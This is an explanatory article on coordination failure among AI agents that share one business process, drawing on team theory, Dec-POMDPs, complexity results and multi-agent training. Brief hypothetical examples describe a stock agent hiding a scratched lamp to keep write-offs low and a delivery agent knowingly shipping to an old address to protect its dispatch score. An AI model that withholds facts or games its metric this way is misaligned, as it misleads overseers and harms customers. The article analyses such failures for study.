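# Partial observability and coordination failure among AI agents that share one process

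## What does it mean for several agents to enact one process?

A process is a set of activities that people or machines carry out in coordination to reach one goal, such as filling a customer's order, paying an expense claim or building a program. The term comes from business process management, the field that studies how organisations arrange and run such work. *Autonomy in Business Process Execution* (Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues, October 2025) points out that the field's informal definitions mention the goal, but its diagrams and formal languages for specifying processes mostly leave it implicit. They specify the steps, which is enough for software that only follows them, but an agent that chooses its own steps also needs to know the goal.

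An agent is anything that observes, chooses and acts, including people, robots and some ordinary programs. In most recent research, the agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) with tools that let it read files, query a database, send a message or place an order.

Suppose a shop sells a lamp online and three agents handle the order. The stock agent checks the warehouse record and reserves a lamp, the payment agent charges the card, and the delivery agent books a courier. A handoff is a point at which one agent's output becomes another's input. The stock agent knows that two lamps remain and that one is scratched, the payment agent knows that the bank approved the charge, and the delivery agent has an address and a weight. An agent's local view is everything it has observed or heard from others up to a given moment. Partial observability is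 the condition in which that view lacks something relevant to the agent's choice, which can include what the other agents know and have done.

The process-level goal is the outcome the whole process exists to produce. Here, the goal is for the customer to have an undamaged lamp and the shop to have the money. An individual goal is what one agent's instructions, rewards or training direct it to achieve. The shop might reasonably ask the stock agent to keep write-offs low, the payment agent to keep fraud low and the delivery agent to keep courier bills low, but none of these is the process-level goal.

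A joint policy gives each agent a decision rule that uses only that agent's local view. For example, the payment agent's rule could be "Charge the card only after the stock agent confirms a reservation." Suppose instead that the payment agent charges at once, while the stock agent gives the last good lamp to someone else. Both agents did their jobs, but the customer has paid and will not get a lamp. This is a coordination failure, which means the agents' choices did not fit together and so led to a worse result than the same agents could have reached with the information and channels they had. The coordination gap is the difference between the three agents' result and that of a single agent handling the whole order.

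Departments have always split orders among themselves, so the problem is old, but AI agents may now make decisions that people used to make. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani et al., 2026), a manifesto by eighteen researchers from universities and companies including IBM, SAP and Meta, describes organisations that are building language models into the software behind their daily operations, hoping to cut costs and ease staff shortages. Older software automates work by executing predefined steps exactly as written. An agent has some autonomy, meaning that it decides how to reach a goal within limits. Most earlier work on agents in business processes dealt with allocating tasks to them, and much less of it dealt with managing agents that make their own decisions.

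The manifesto's running example is a manufacturer that takes on new suppliers. A buyer agent requests quotations, compares them and chooses suppliers. Supplier agents, some human and some AI, then work to fulfil their winning bids, and one of them may have its own restriction, such as being able to serve only one region. A legal agent checks the contracts without knowing about the wider process. Such a system has no single point of truth. Each agent works from its own picture of the process, and outsiders who ask two agents the same question may have to tolerate different answers.

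Calvanese and colleagues set out a programme in their manifesto but measure nothing, and they ask for empirical research to confirm or challenge their assumptions. However, *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out digital work, reports that people already hand complex tasks to agents in software engineering, office work, enterprise operations and science. It also reports that the leading coding agents can support work that runs over several days and sessions.

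### One decision-maker or several

The 2025 paper by Calvanese and colleagues, which came out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany that May, distinguishes two ways of running a process with AI. Under centralised intelligence, the paper treats the AI agents as a single entity that directs the whole process, with everything inside it visible and coordinated. Under distributed intelligence, the agents enact the process as resources, much as clerks or machines would, and each makes its own decisions.

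The number of programs a company runs does not determine whether its intelligence is centralised or distributed. Five models that see everything and act on one plan count as a single decision-maker for this purpose. Even with centralised intelligence, the outside world may still be random and partly hidden. A single all-seeing agent at the lamp shop would know everything the shop itself had done, but not whether the customer would be at home on Tuesday. Agents in a distributed process lack full knowledge of both the outside world and what their own process has done.

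Calvanese and colleagues name three difficulties that arise when several agents enact one process. An agent may see only part of what the others are doing (partial observability), coordination may take effort, and agents' goals may clash with each other or with the goal of the process.

*AUTOBIZ*, the seminar report by De Giacomo, Dumas and colleagues, puts the point about effort more strongly, describing coordination as "effortful and not always possible". It also has an example to which all three can be applied. A customer sends a retailer a wishlist in ordinary language. The retailer turns it into a proposal and adds a gift of either chocolate or wine if some items are out of stock. If the customer says no, the retailer tries again, making at most three proposals in total. The objective is to maximize the margin on accepted proposals, after the cost of gifts. Underage customers may not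 receive wine, and no item's price may rise from one proposal to the next.

A single agent can do all of this with one file. If several agents divide the work, the agent that picks the gift needs the customer's age, which only the agent that read the wishlist may have seen. The agent that writes the second proposal needs the prices in the first. Someone has to know that these facts must be passed along, and passing them along takes time and messages. If the retailer judges the gift agent by how many customers accept, that agent also has an incentive to give away expensive wine, which reduces the retailer's margin.

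Partial observability also makes company-wide rules hard to follow. An overall spending limit applies to all purchases together, but a purchasing agent that sees only its own orders cannot tell how much of the limit is left. Calvanese and colleagues suggest turning such a limit into local ones that each agent can obey without seeing the whole process. However, one agent may then run out of budget while another has some left unused.

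### Why no agent sees everything

Some of the limits come from how language-model agents work. A model can take account only of the text in its context window, which is the text it reads before producing more. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes agent teams, in which one session leads, assigns tasks and combines the results, while each teammate has its own context window and exchanges messages with the others. A lighter arrangement uses subagents, which work in separate context windows and return only their results. Anthropic presents this separation as a benefit because it keeps exploration out of the main conversation, but it also keeps out anything a subagent noticed and did not include in its results.

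The program around the model, which Xu and colleagues call the harness, matters as much as the model. It assembles the context, carries out the model's actions and returns the results. An agent may therefore lack information from a file it has permission to open, because the harness never put the contents into the context. Isolated workspaces also hide information. If two programming agents each edit a separate copy of the same code, neither sees the other's changes until someone merges the copies.

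An agent's information can also go out of date. The *Web Services Glossary* (2004), from the web standards consortium W3C, describes an asynchronous interaction as one where the receiver may deal with a reply at some indeterminate point in the future. The payment agent may read at noon that one lamp is left, and that may be false by five past twelve. An agent can also lose details of its own past, since the manifesto warns that agents in long or busy processes cannot keep every event they have observed and will have to rely on summaries.

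Other limits are deliberate. Access rights, for example, keep customers' card numbers from the delivery agent. In the manifesto, Calvanese and colleagues treat a limited view as a protection, because an agent that can see and do only what its part requires will do less damage if an attacker manipulates it.

Separate ownership can also limit what one agent sees of another. The courier's agent, for example, belongs to the courier, not the shop. Google's early specification of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents from different makers, lists among its goals that agents should cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools". Under version 1.0, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, an agent can see a card that states what the other agent can do, an identifier for the task, and the states that the task passes through.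 The shop's agent would learn that the delivery is in progress, but not that the courier's agent plans to wait until Monday to deliver the parcel.

Letting every agent see everything is a real option for some processes inside one firm, but not for many others. Better engineering can lengthen a context window or speed up a message, but it will not make a courier share its records with every shop.

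### Orchestration and choreography

If each agent sees only part of the process, their work has to be coordinated. Two classic approaches, both older than language models, are orchestration and choreography. In orchestration, a central agent or program called the orchestrator assigns work to the others, decides when they do it, and collects their results. In choreography, the participants are peers that follow an agreed pattern of messages without a central director.

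In a post to a W3C mailing list, David Burdett, then at the software company Commerce One, distinguished orchestration from choreography. A business that fills orders with its own sales, stock and fulfilment systems has complete control over how they fit together, which is orchestration. When two independent businesses deal with each other, neither can direct the other, so they need a definition of which messages pass between them, in what order and under which conditions. W3C's own work on choreography explicitly requires the sender and receiver to know and agree in advance on the format and sequence of their messages. Ideally the agreement is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

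Partial observability is easy to see in a choreography. Under *Business Process Model and Notation, v2.0*, the 2011 edition of the standard notation for process diagrams, a choreography has no central control and no central store of data. A participant can judge how far the process has got only from the messages that have passed. A branch in the process ("if the customer accepts, ship") can depend only on data carried by an earlier message. The standard recommends that designers keep asking, "what information do the Participants in the Choreography have?" Two participants can both tell whose turn it is, but with three or more, a participant may have no way to know that its turn has come. The standard gives the example of a delivery schedule that a supplier, a retailer, a shipper and a consignee settle among themselves. If two of the messages are swapped by mistake, the retailer and the consignee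 each wait for the other to write first, and neither can see why the process has stalled.

One remedy is to write a single global description of the interaction and derive each participant's instructions from it. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) applies this to language-model agents. Its method produces a local program for every participant and uses an explicit broadcast to announce each choice of branch. The guarantees cover the exchange of messages, but not what a model writes inside them.

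The words have since taken on looser meanings. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems with several language-model agents, uses "orchestration" for any coordination structure, whether centralised, distributed or a mixture of the two. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) includes "self-orchestration", where agents pick their own tasks, alongside the more familiar supervisor that sends billing questions to a finance agent and legal ones to a compliance agent. A reader therefore can't assume that a recent paper using the word describes a system with a director.

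Centralised intelligence, in Calvanese and colleagues' sense, means that a single decision-maker sees the whole process. An orchestrator usually does not have that full view. If its subagents return only results, it sees only those results. Like most human managers, it has authority over the process but only a partial view of it.

### Three causes that look alike from outside

The day after ordering the lamp, the customer moves house and writes to the shop with the new address, but the lamp goes to the old one.

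Perhaps the message reached the payment agent, which updated the billing record and passed nothing on. In that case, the delivery agent was missing information, because it never had the new address.

The delivery agent may instead have received the new address, among forty other messages, but printed the label from the original order. In that case, it failed to use information it had received.

Conflicting goals could also explain the error. Suppose the delivery agent received the message and took it into account. The shop scores that agent on same-day dispatch, and a new label would have delayed the parcel by a day, so the agent sent it on time to the wrong house.

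The customer cannot tell these cases apart, because the lamp is missing in all of them. We can distinguish them by asking what change would have saved the delivery. Forwarding the address helps only if the delivery agent lacked it. A model that makes better use of its context helps only if the address was there but had no effect. A different score helps only if the agent had a reason to ignore what it knew. A shop that responds to every lost parcel by adding more messages between agents will therefore fix only the losses caused by missing information.

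When an agent lacked information, we also need to check whether the agents could have avoided the loss. If the payment agent could have forwarded the address, the lost parcel is a coordination failure in the strict sense. If it had no channel to the other agent, and no better joint policy was available, the agents did as well as they could. The loss then resulted from their partial view, and the shop needs a new channel or a different division of work.

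Theory can completely isolate two of the causes, partial observability and conflicting goals. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the standard model for agents with different local views, gives them all the same reward, so conflicting goals can't cause a failure. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each agent its own goal and assumes that every agent sees the full history of the process. Neither model covers failure to use information received, because both assume that an agent's strategy can draw on everything in its view, an assumption that has to be tested for language models.

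In a working system, the causes also contribute to one another. For example, the stock agent, which is instructed to keep write-offs low, finds a scratch on the last lamp. Reporting the scratch would mean a write-off, so it reports only that a lamp is in stock. The payment agent then charges the card and the delivery agent ships the lamp, neither knowing about the scratch. A log of the messages would show that this information was missing, but it was missing because of the stock agent's instructions.

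## What does a partial view cost agents that share one goal?

Economists studied this question before computer scientists did. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), Jacob Marschak began a mathematical study of organisations with the team, which he called "a particularly simple form of organization". Members of a team make different decisions and may know different things when they make them, but they all want the same outcome. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, adds that members also agree, before anyone observes anything, on how likely each event is. The theory falls between the study of one person deciding under uncertainty and game theory, where the players may want different things.

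Few real organisations meet that definition, although *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) notes that economists have often used "team" and "organization" as synonyms. The definition is useful because, like the Dec-POMDP, it rules out conflicting goals as a cause of loss.

Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, gives the formal version. Chance picks a state of the world s with probability p(s). Member i observes ηᵢ(s), which may reveal only part of that state, and follows a decision rule δᵢ that turns the observation into an action. The team then receives a payoff u, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions. The best rules are those that maximise the expected payoff:

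Σ p(s) · u(s, δ₁(η₁(s)), …, δₙ(ηₙ(s))), summed over all states s.

The functions ηᵢ make up the information structure, which determines what each agent sees. A designer may be able to choose both the information structure and the rules. Radner (1959), in *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems*, called choosing both the central problem of the theory.

Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, modeled several enterprises that share one scarce resource. Each enterprise manager knows the local production conditions, and a resource manager knows the total supply. They compared four information structures: no communication, one exchange of a price and the resulting demands, full reports to the resource manager, and complete information for everyone. The single exchange gave the same expected output as full reports. Its percentage loss compared with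 complete information shrank towards zero as the number of enterprises grew. These results rely on quadratic production functions, so they don't show that limited communication is always nearly as good as complete information.

Groves and Radner asked readers to picture each manager as a computer programmed by an engineer who has only limited communication channels. They left out what would make a real manager follow the program. Their description now fits software agents fairly literally.

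### Two agents and one order

A small example shows what a partial view costs. A warehouse agent sees whether the stock for an order is good, and a payment agent sees whether the payment is good. Each is good with probability 0.8, independently of the other. Both agents must choose at the same moment, without exchanging messages, whether to act (pack the lamp, charge the card) or hold. They share the resulting reward:

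| | Both act | Exactly one acts | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and payment both good | +10 | −4 | 0 |
| Either one bad | −10 | −4 | 0 |

With full information, both agents would act when both conditions are good and hold otherwise. Both conditions are good in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of orders, so the average reward would be 0.64 × 10 = 6.4 per order.

The two agents can't follow that plan using only their own signals. When the stock is good, the warehouse agent should act if the payment is good and hold if it is bad, but it doesn't know which it is. It has only four rules to choose from: always act, never act, act on good stock, or act on bad stock. The payment agent has four matching rules, which makes 16 joint policies, few enough to check by hand.

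The best policy is for each agent to act only when its own signal is good. In 64% of orders both signals are good, so both agents act and the team earns 10. In 32% exactly one signal is good, so one agent acts alone and the team loses 4. In the remaining 4% both agents hold and the team earns nothing. The average per order is 6.4 − 1.28 = 5.12. The team would average only 2.8 if both agents always acted, and 4.0 if one always acted while the other followed its signal.

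The partial view therefore reduces the reward by 1.28 per order, a fifth of what is available with full information. The agents had no better joint policy without messages, so this loss is not strictly a coordination failure. Messages could recover at most this amount, before subtracting their own cost.

The loss depends heavily on how well each agent can guess the other's signal. If each condition were good with probability 0.95, full information would yield about 9.03 and the best joint policy about 8.65, a loss of 4%. At 0.5, the figures would be 2.5 and 0.5, a loss of 80%. Below about 0.44, the agents would do best to refuse every order, although anyone who could see both signals could still find profitable ones.

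### A poor joint policy that neither agent can improve alone

If both agents always hold, the shop never ships a lamp and earns 0. If the warehouse agent alone starts to act on good stock, it acts without its partner in 80% of orders and loses an average of 3.2 per order. It loses 4 per order if it always acts, and 0.8 if it acts only on bad stock. The payment agent would lose the same amounts by changing alone. Neither agent can improve the result by changing only its own rule, but they would earn 5.12 if both started acting on good signals.

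Varaiya calls such rules "person-by-person satisfactory", meaning that no member can raise the team's expected payoff by changing only its own rule. The best joint policy also has this property. Of the 16 joint policies here, only these two have it, and the best is worth 5.12 more than the other. An agent that tests only changes to its own behaviour cannot tell from those tests which of the two the team is using.

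When both agents always hold, they fail to coordinate even in the strict sense, because they could do better with the information they already have. They have exactly the same goal, so a shared goal doesn't prevent coordination failure. Giving one agent a conflicting goal would add another possible cause of loss.

What each agent expects of the other can keep both holding or lead both to act. Suppose the payment agent always holds on a bad payment, but acts on a good one with probability q. A warehouse agent that sees good stock can expect 11.2q − 4 from acting and −3.2q from holding. Acting is better once q exceeds 5/18, or about 28%, so the warehouse agent needs some reason to expect its partner to act, but doesn't need to be sure.

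Some teams cannot get stuck like this. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) describes a theorem that Radner published in 1962. It covers a class of teams whose cost functions are smooth and strictly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). In those teams, rules that no member can improve alone are also the best rules for the whole team. Such a team might adjust temperatures or production quantities by small amounts. The theorem does not apply to the lamp shop, which has to choose between acting and holding.

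Radner's theorem also assumes a static team, in which no member's action changes what another member observes. When actions do affect observations, even a problem with simple ingredients can be hard. Hans Witsenhausen constructed an example with linear equations, quadratic costs and bell-curve noise, a combination that gives linear rules in static teams. In his example, one agent's action affects the other's noisy observation, and the best rules are not linear. In 2015 Gupta and colleagues reported that the explicit form of these rules was still unknown. Actions commonly affect observations in business processes, since every handoff makes one agent's output part of what another agent sees.

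### From one decision to many

*Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes team problems as a static simplification of decentralised Markov decision problems, in which the agents act repeatedly while the world changes. The Dec-POMDP is the general model of this kind. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines it by the following elements, here with examples from the order process.

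| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, I | The decision-makers | The warehouse agent and the payment agent |
| States, S | The situations the world can be in, with a probability for each at the start | Four combinations of good or bad stock and payment |
| Actions, Aᵢ | What agent i can do at each step | Act or hold |
| Transition function, T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions | The chance that a replacement lamp arrives by tomorrow |
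| Reward function, R | One number for the whole team, given the state and everyone's actions | +10, −10, −4 or 0 |
| Observations, Oᵢ | What agent i can see at each step | "Stock good" or "stock bad" |
| Observation function, O | The probability of each combination of observations, given the actions and the new state | Certainty, if both agents' checks are always right |
| Horizon, H | The number of steps | 1 for a single decision |
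| Discount factor, γ | How much a reward counts if it comes one step later | 1, meaning no discount, for a single decision |

At each step, all the agents choose actions at once. The world then moves to a new state, the team receives one reward, and each agent gets its own observation. Because observations come after actions, a modeller who wants the agents to observe something before they first act can add an opening step in which they all wait.

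A policy πᵢ for agent i maps its local history hᵢ, which is everything it has done and observed so far, to its next action aᵢ = πᵢ(hᵢ). The policy therefore can't depend on the state itself, or on anything another agent has seen but not communicated. Amato notes that there is always a deterministic joint policy among the best ones, so the agents never need to act randomly to maximize expected reward.

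Agents often need to remember more than their latest observation. Suppose both agents check their records in the morning, but the records are locked by the time they must choose. Each agent's latest observation is then "record locked", whether its earlier signal was good or bad. If both remember their morning signals, they can still earn 5.12 per order. If both use only the latest observation, their best option is to always act, which earns 2.8. If only the warehouse agent forgets, they can earn at most 4.0. Amato points out that rules based on the latest observation are sufficient for some simple problems but can be arbitrarily worse than rules based on history.

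Researchers now also use the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) to describe teams of language models. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) adds the language model's vocabulary, context window length and maximum response length to the definition. Each agent keeps its own context and chooses a response based on its own history. *DynaHMRC* (2026) applies a Dec-POMDP to teams of different kinds of robots. A function translates each robot's observation into ordinary language, and a language model chooses the robot's next action based on that text, its memory, feedback on earlier actions and the current leader's plan.

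In these systems, the text in the context serves as the agent's history. A program that shortens this text to save space may remove the equivalent of the morning's stock check.

### Why the best joint policy is hard to find

A single agent with a partial view can compress its history into a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. If two histories lead to the same belief, the agent can make the same choice after both. An agent in a team also has to consider what the others have seen, because that determines what they will do.

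For example, a warehouse agent that finds bad stock knows that the order should not go ahead. It still expects to lose 3.2 if it holds, because there is an 80% chance that the payment is good and the payment agent will charge the card. If the process continues for several steps, each agent must also consider how its earlier actions affected what the other saw and what the other may have concluded from it.

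The number of possible policies grows very fast with the number of rounds. In one round, with a binary signal and a binary choice, each agent has two possible histories and four possible policies. Over three rounds, each has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 histories and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies, so two agents have about 268 million joint policies. Over five rounds, they have about 2 × 10³⁷.

Amato uses such counts to give an intuition for the difficulty, but they don't fully explain it. A central controller that sees both signals has more policies to choose from (256 in the single-order example, including the two agents' 16), but its problem is easier because it can choose separately for each combination of signals. The warehouse agent must make the same choice on good stock whether the payment is good or bad, so improving the result in one case may worsen it in the other.

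Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, published in 2002, measured how much harder this makes planning. They asked whether any joint policy reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps. Complexity theory sorts such yes-or-no problems by the time or memory that they require as they get larger:

- For one agent that sees the full state, the problem is P-complete. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
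- For one agent with a partial view, it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, though the best known algorithms for the hardest of them take exponential time.
- For two or more agents with different partial views, it is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems for which a machine that guessed the right solution could confirm it in exponential time.

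"Complete" means that a problem belongs to its class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. For these results, Bernstein and colleagues assumed that there are fewer steps than states. They needed this assumption to show that the problems belong to their classes, but even without it the problems are at least as hard as every problem in those classes.

No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP, even if P equals NP, because P and NEXP are provably different. If NEXP also differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, then the worst cases take more than exponential time. Most experts expect that NEXP and EXP differ, but nobody has proved it.

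Bernstein and colleagues prove that the problem belongs to NEXP by describing a machine that guesses a joint policy, writes it down and calculates its expected reward, all in exponential time. They prove that it is as hard as any problem in NEXP by turning a tiling puzzle into a planning problem for two agents.

The simpler version of that second part is in an earlier conference paper with the same title by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), presented in 2000 and reposted in 2013. The puzzle gives a set of tile types and rules for which types may go next to or above each other. The task is to decide whether the tiles can fill an n by n board under those rules, starting with a particular tile in one corner. Writing down n takes only a few digits, so a very short description can specify a huge board.

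In the planning problem, the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent must name a tile for its square. If the squares are the same, the agents must name the same tile. If the squares are neighbours, their tiles must be allowed next to each other. The corner square must have the right tile. The team gets 0 if the answers satisfy these rules and −1 otherwise.

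Neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so each needs an answer ready for every square. The answers must also fit together for every pair of squares the environment could choose. The agents can guarantee a reward of 0 only if both follow the same complete, valid tiling. An algorithm that could plan for any two agents could therefore solve any tiling puzzle, and tiling is known to be NEXP-complete.

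On a board 1,024 squares wide, the environment reveals the two positions in only 40 steps, one binary digit at a time, but the agents' rules have to cover more than a million squares. A controller that saw both positions wouldn't need a complete tiling, because it could pick two tiles that are legal for those positions.

The 2002 paper shows that planning for two agents is just as hard even if their observations together always reveal the full state. The order example is such a case, since the two agents together know everything relevant and the only difficulty is that neither knows all of it. The conference paper had proved this only for three or more agents and left the two-agent case open.

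Even a single decision can be hard to plan. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, considered two agents who must always make compatible choices without communicating. If each agent has two options, an algorithm can quickly determine whether any decision rules guarantee this, but the problem becomes NP-complete if one agent has a third option. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, showed that it is also NP-complete for three agents with two options each.

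Varaiya suggested in 1972 that finding the best rules for a team generally takes much more computation than finding them for a central decision-maker. On that view, dividing up decisions is a poor way to save planning effort, and a designer would do it only when physical or institutional limits required it. Access rights and separate ownership are such limits, so the harder problem is sometimes unavoidable.

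### When no planning algorithm can always answer

The goal in a Dec-POMDP is a high average reward. Some designers want a guarantee instead, such as "every paid order eventually ships and no unpaid order ever does". In distributed synthesis, a designer specifies the required behaviour in a formal language and draws a diagram of which processors communicate with which. The task is to find programs for the processors that together meet the specification whatever their environment does. *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1990) studies this problem for programs with a finite number of internal states.

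No algorithm can correctly determine, for every specification, whether suitable distributed programs exist. Finkbeiner and Schewe explain in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* that this problem is undecidable even for two processes that receive separate inputs from the environment and do not communicate. The problem is solvable for a single process.

Dec-POMDPs with an unlimited number of steps are also undecidable, as Bernstein and colleagues note, but this follows from the same result for a single agent with a partial view. Pnueli and Rosner's result is stronger evidence about coordination, because their problem becomes undecidable only when a second process has its own view.

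Finkbeiner and Schewe found that the problem is decidable for a given communication diagram if and only if the diagram has no information fork. In an information fork, two processes each receive something from the environment that the other can't work out. The warehouse and payment agents form a fork, because one learns about stock and the other about payments. If the payment agent also received every stock report, it would know everything the warehouse agent knows, and the fork would disappear.

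A pipeline, in which information passes along a single line of processes, has no fork, but some arrangements with more connections do. For example, in a ring of five processes that send messages in both directions, two of them can receive different information. The problem becomes decidable if the designer removes one of those two processes or fixes its program in advance. More communication channels therefore don't necessarily make a system easier to plan. Being able to rank the processes so that each has at least as much information as those below it helps more.

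Other researchers made the problem decidable by changing its assumptions. *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (Genest, Gimbert and colleagues, 2012) lets processes exchange everything they know about their past whenever they take part in a shared action. An algorithm can then solve the problem if the communication links form no loops, but its running time can grow as a tower of exponentials as high as the tree of processes. *Distributed Synthesis* (2013) instead restricts the specification language. Under one of its restricted languages, the problem is decidable for every communication diagram, but it is still NEXP-complete.

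### What worst-case results leave open

These results apply to every algorithm, so a more capable model cannot avoid them by reasoning better. They rule out a general method that quickly finds the best joint policy for every possible process, but a particular process can still be easy. Anyone can solve the order example by hand, even though it has a fork and two partial views. Other processes may be easier because they have few steps, few relevant signals or parts that hardly affect each other. A designer may also be satisfied with a good policy that isn't the best.

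*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) describes a search algorithm that gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy to plan over more steps. It reduces computation partly by letting agents remember only a limited window of recent observations. The algorithm matched the best existing methods overall and beat them on several benchmarks.

They also calculate an upper limit on any joint policy's reward by pretending that the agents occasionally learn the full state. Extra information can't lower the best possible reward, so the true optimum can't be above this limit. For the single order, full information gives a limit of 6.4. A designer with a policy worth 5.12 would know, without checking the other 15 policies, that none could beat it by more than 1.28.

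### Training together and acting separately

The most common way to learn policies for cooperating agents is centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, often in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use information that the agents won't have later, such as the full state or what every agent has seen and done. After training, each agent must choose its actions using only its own history. Amato traces the idea back to team theory, where a planner works out a solution for the whole team and gives each member its part. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes CTDE as the dominant approach for cooperating agents, and calls it a design principle that covers many algorithms.

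One family of methods, which includes MADDPG, COMA and MAPPO, trains a critic, a model that estimates how much reward a situation or a combination of actions will bring. In the order example, the critic would receive both signals and both actions in thousands of simulated orders, while each agent would receive only its own signal. The training algorithm would adjust each agent's policy towards actions that the critic rated highly, then discard the critic before the agents handled real orders.

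Another family of methods learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team. The simplest method, VDN, adds them up, so each agent can choose separately by taking the action with its own highest value. However, a sum cannot fully describe the order example, because it has to give acting the same advantage whatever the other agent does. When both signals are good, acting improves the result by 14 if the other agent also acts, but worsens it by 4 if the other holds. Later methods such as QMIX and QPLEX allow more complicated combinations.

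Training can also end in the poor joint policy where both agents always hold. Suppose both agents hold on bad signals and act on good ones with the same probability q. Their average reward is 11.52q² − 6.4q, which falls until q reaches about 0.28 and then rises. An algorithm that makes small improvements from q = 0.5 will move towards always acting on a good signal, which earns 5.12. If it starts from q = 0.2, it will move towards never acting, which earns 0. An accurate critic doesn't remove this risk, because the algorithm still only compares the current policy with similar ones. Bernstein and colleagues noted in 2002 that the approximate methods then available could at best guarantee a local optimum of this kind. Trying several starting points helps in a problem this small, but doesn't guarantee finding the best policy in a large one.

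Even perfect training would reach 5.12 in this example, not 6.4. The critic may have seen both signals during training, but the warehouse agent still can't see the payment when it handles a real order. CTDE can therefore reduce coordination failure but can't remove the loss caused by the partial view.

Researchers have begun to apply the approach to language models. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) describes a critic that reads the full transcript, tool logs and unfinished work during training. The critic can learn to recognise problems that no single agent would see, such as repeated reviews that add nothing or a planner that creates tasks nobody finishes. Once deployed, each agent gets only the relevant part of the work, a short summary from the other roles and a limited history. This keeps prompts short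 and respects access controls, but the agents then depend on what the summary includes. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (October 2026) also trains language models with a critic and has each agent act from its own context.

All of these methods need a period of joint training. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, warns that the central infrastructure this requires may be impractical in fully distributed systems or where privacy matters. A shop can't easily train its agents together with a courier's agent if the courier won't share its records. Amato notes that when joint training is impossible, the agents have to learn separately while they interact.

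For a small process, a person can do the central planning instead. The two agents in the order example need no training if their designer tells each one to act when its own signal is good and to expect the other to do the same.

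## When is communication worth its cost, and what can it not settle?

The lamp shop's two agents earn 5.12 per order without messages and could earn 6.4 if both saw everything. Messages can therefore add at most 1.28 per order, and they are worth sending only if they cost less than they add. The value of communication is the increase in the team's expected reward from using messages, minus their expected cost.

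Communication can use bandwidth, risk revealing information to competitors, and require computing what to send (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*). A message to a language model also takes up space in its context window.

### What a message is worth in the order example

Each message costs c, in the same units as the reward. We assume for now that every message arrives and that both agents wait for messages before choosing.

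If the warehouse agent always reports its signal to the payment agent, the payment agent can charge the card only when both stock and payment are good. The warehouse agent still observes only the stock, so it packs the lamp whenever the stock is good. In 16% of orders, it packs the lamp but the card isn't charged because the payment is bad. The average reward is 6.4 − 0.16 × 4 = 5.76, before subtracting the cost of the message.

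If both agents always report, they earn 6.4 − 2c, which is better than 5.12 only when c is below 0.64. But 80% of those reports say that all is well, which the other agent would have guessed. If each agent instead reports only bad news and treats silence as good news, both still learn everything they need, but they send only 0.4 messages per order on average.

| What the agents send | Messages per order | Average reward | Better than no messages when |
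|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5.12 | |
| The warehouse agent always reports | 1 | 5.76 − c | c < 0.64 |
| Both always report | 2 | 6.4 − 2c | c < 0.64 |
| Each reports only good news | 1.6 | 6.4 − 1.6c | c < 0.8 |
| Each reports only bad news | 0.4 | 6.4 − 0.4c | c < 3.2 |

Constant reporting stops being worthwhile at a certain communication cost, but reporting only bad news is still worthwhile at five times that cost. This requires both agents to know the reporting rule in advance and to know when a warning would have arrived.

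### Adding messages to the standard model

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) extends the decentralised model with a set of messages for each agent. At every step, the agents observe, send messages, update their beliefs and then act. Each agent therefore needs one rule for what to send and another for what to do. The team's reward is the sum of a reward for actions and a reward for messages. The reward for messages is never positive, so a message can help only by changing what an agent does later.

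When sending messages doesn't reduce the agents' reward, they can do no better than to send every observation. Pynadath and Tambe prove this by noting that an agent that receives every observation can work out what it would have known under any other messaging rule, and act accordingly. If messages also arrive instantly, all the agents have the same history whenever they choose an action, so a single agent that received all the observations and chose all the actions could do exactly the same.

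Free communication makes planning much easier, reducing the problem from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same class as planning for one agent with a partial view. If the agents' combined observations always reveal the full state, the problem becomes P-complete. When messages have a cost, the general problem is NEXP-complete again. Goldman and Zilberstein explain that the cost may be too high for the agents to send any messages, in which case they face the original problem without communication.

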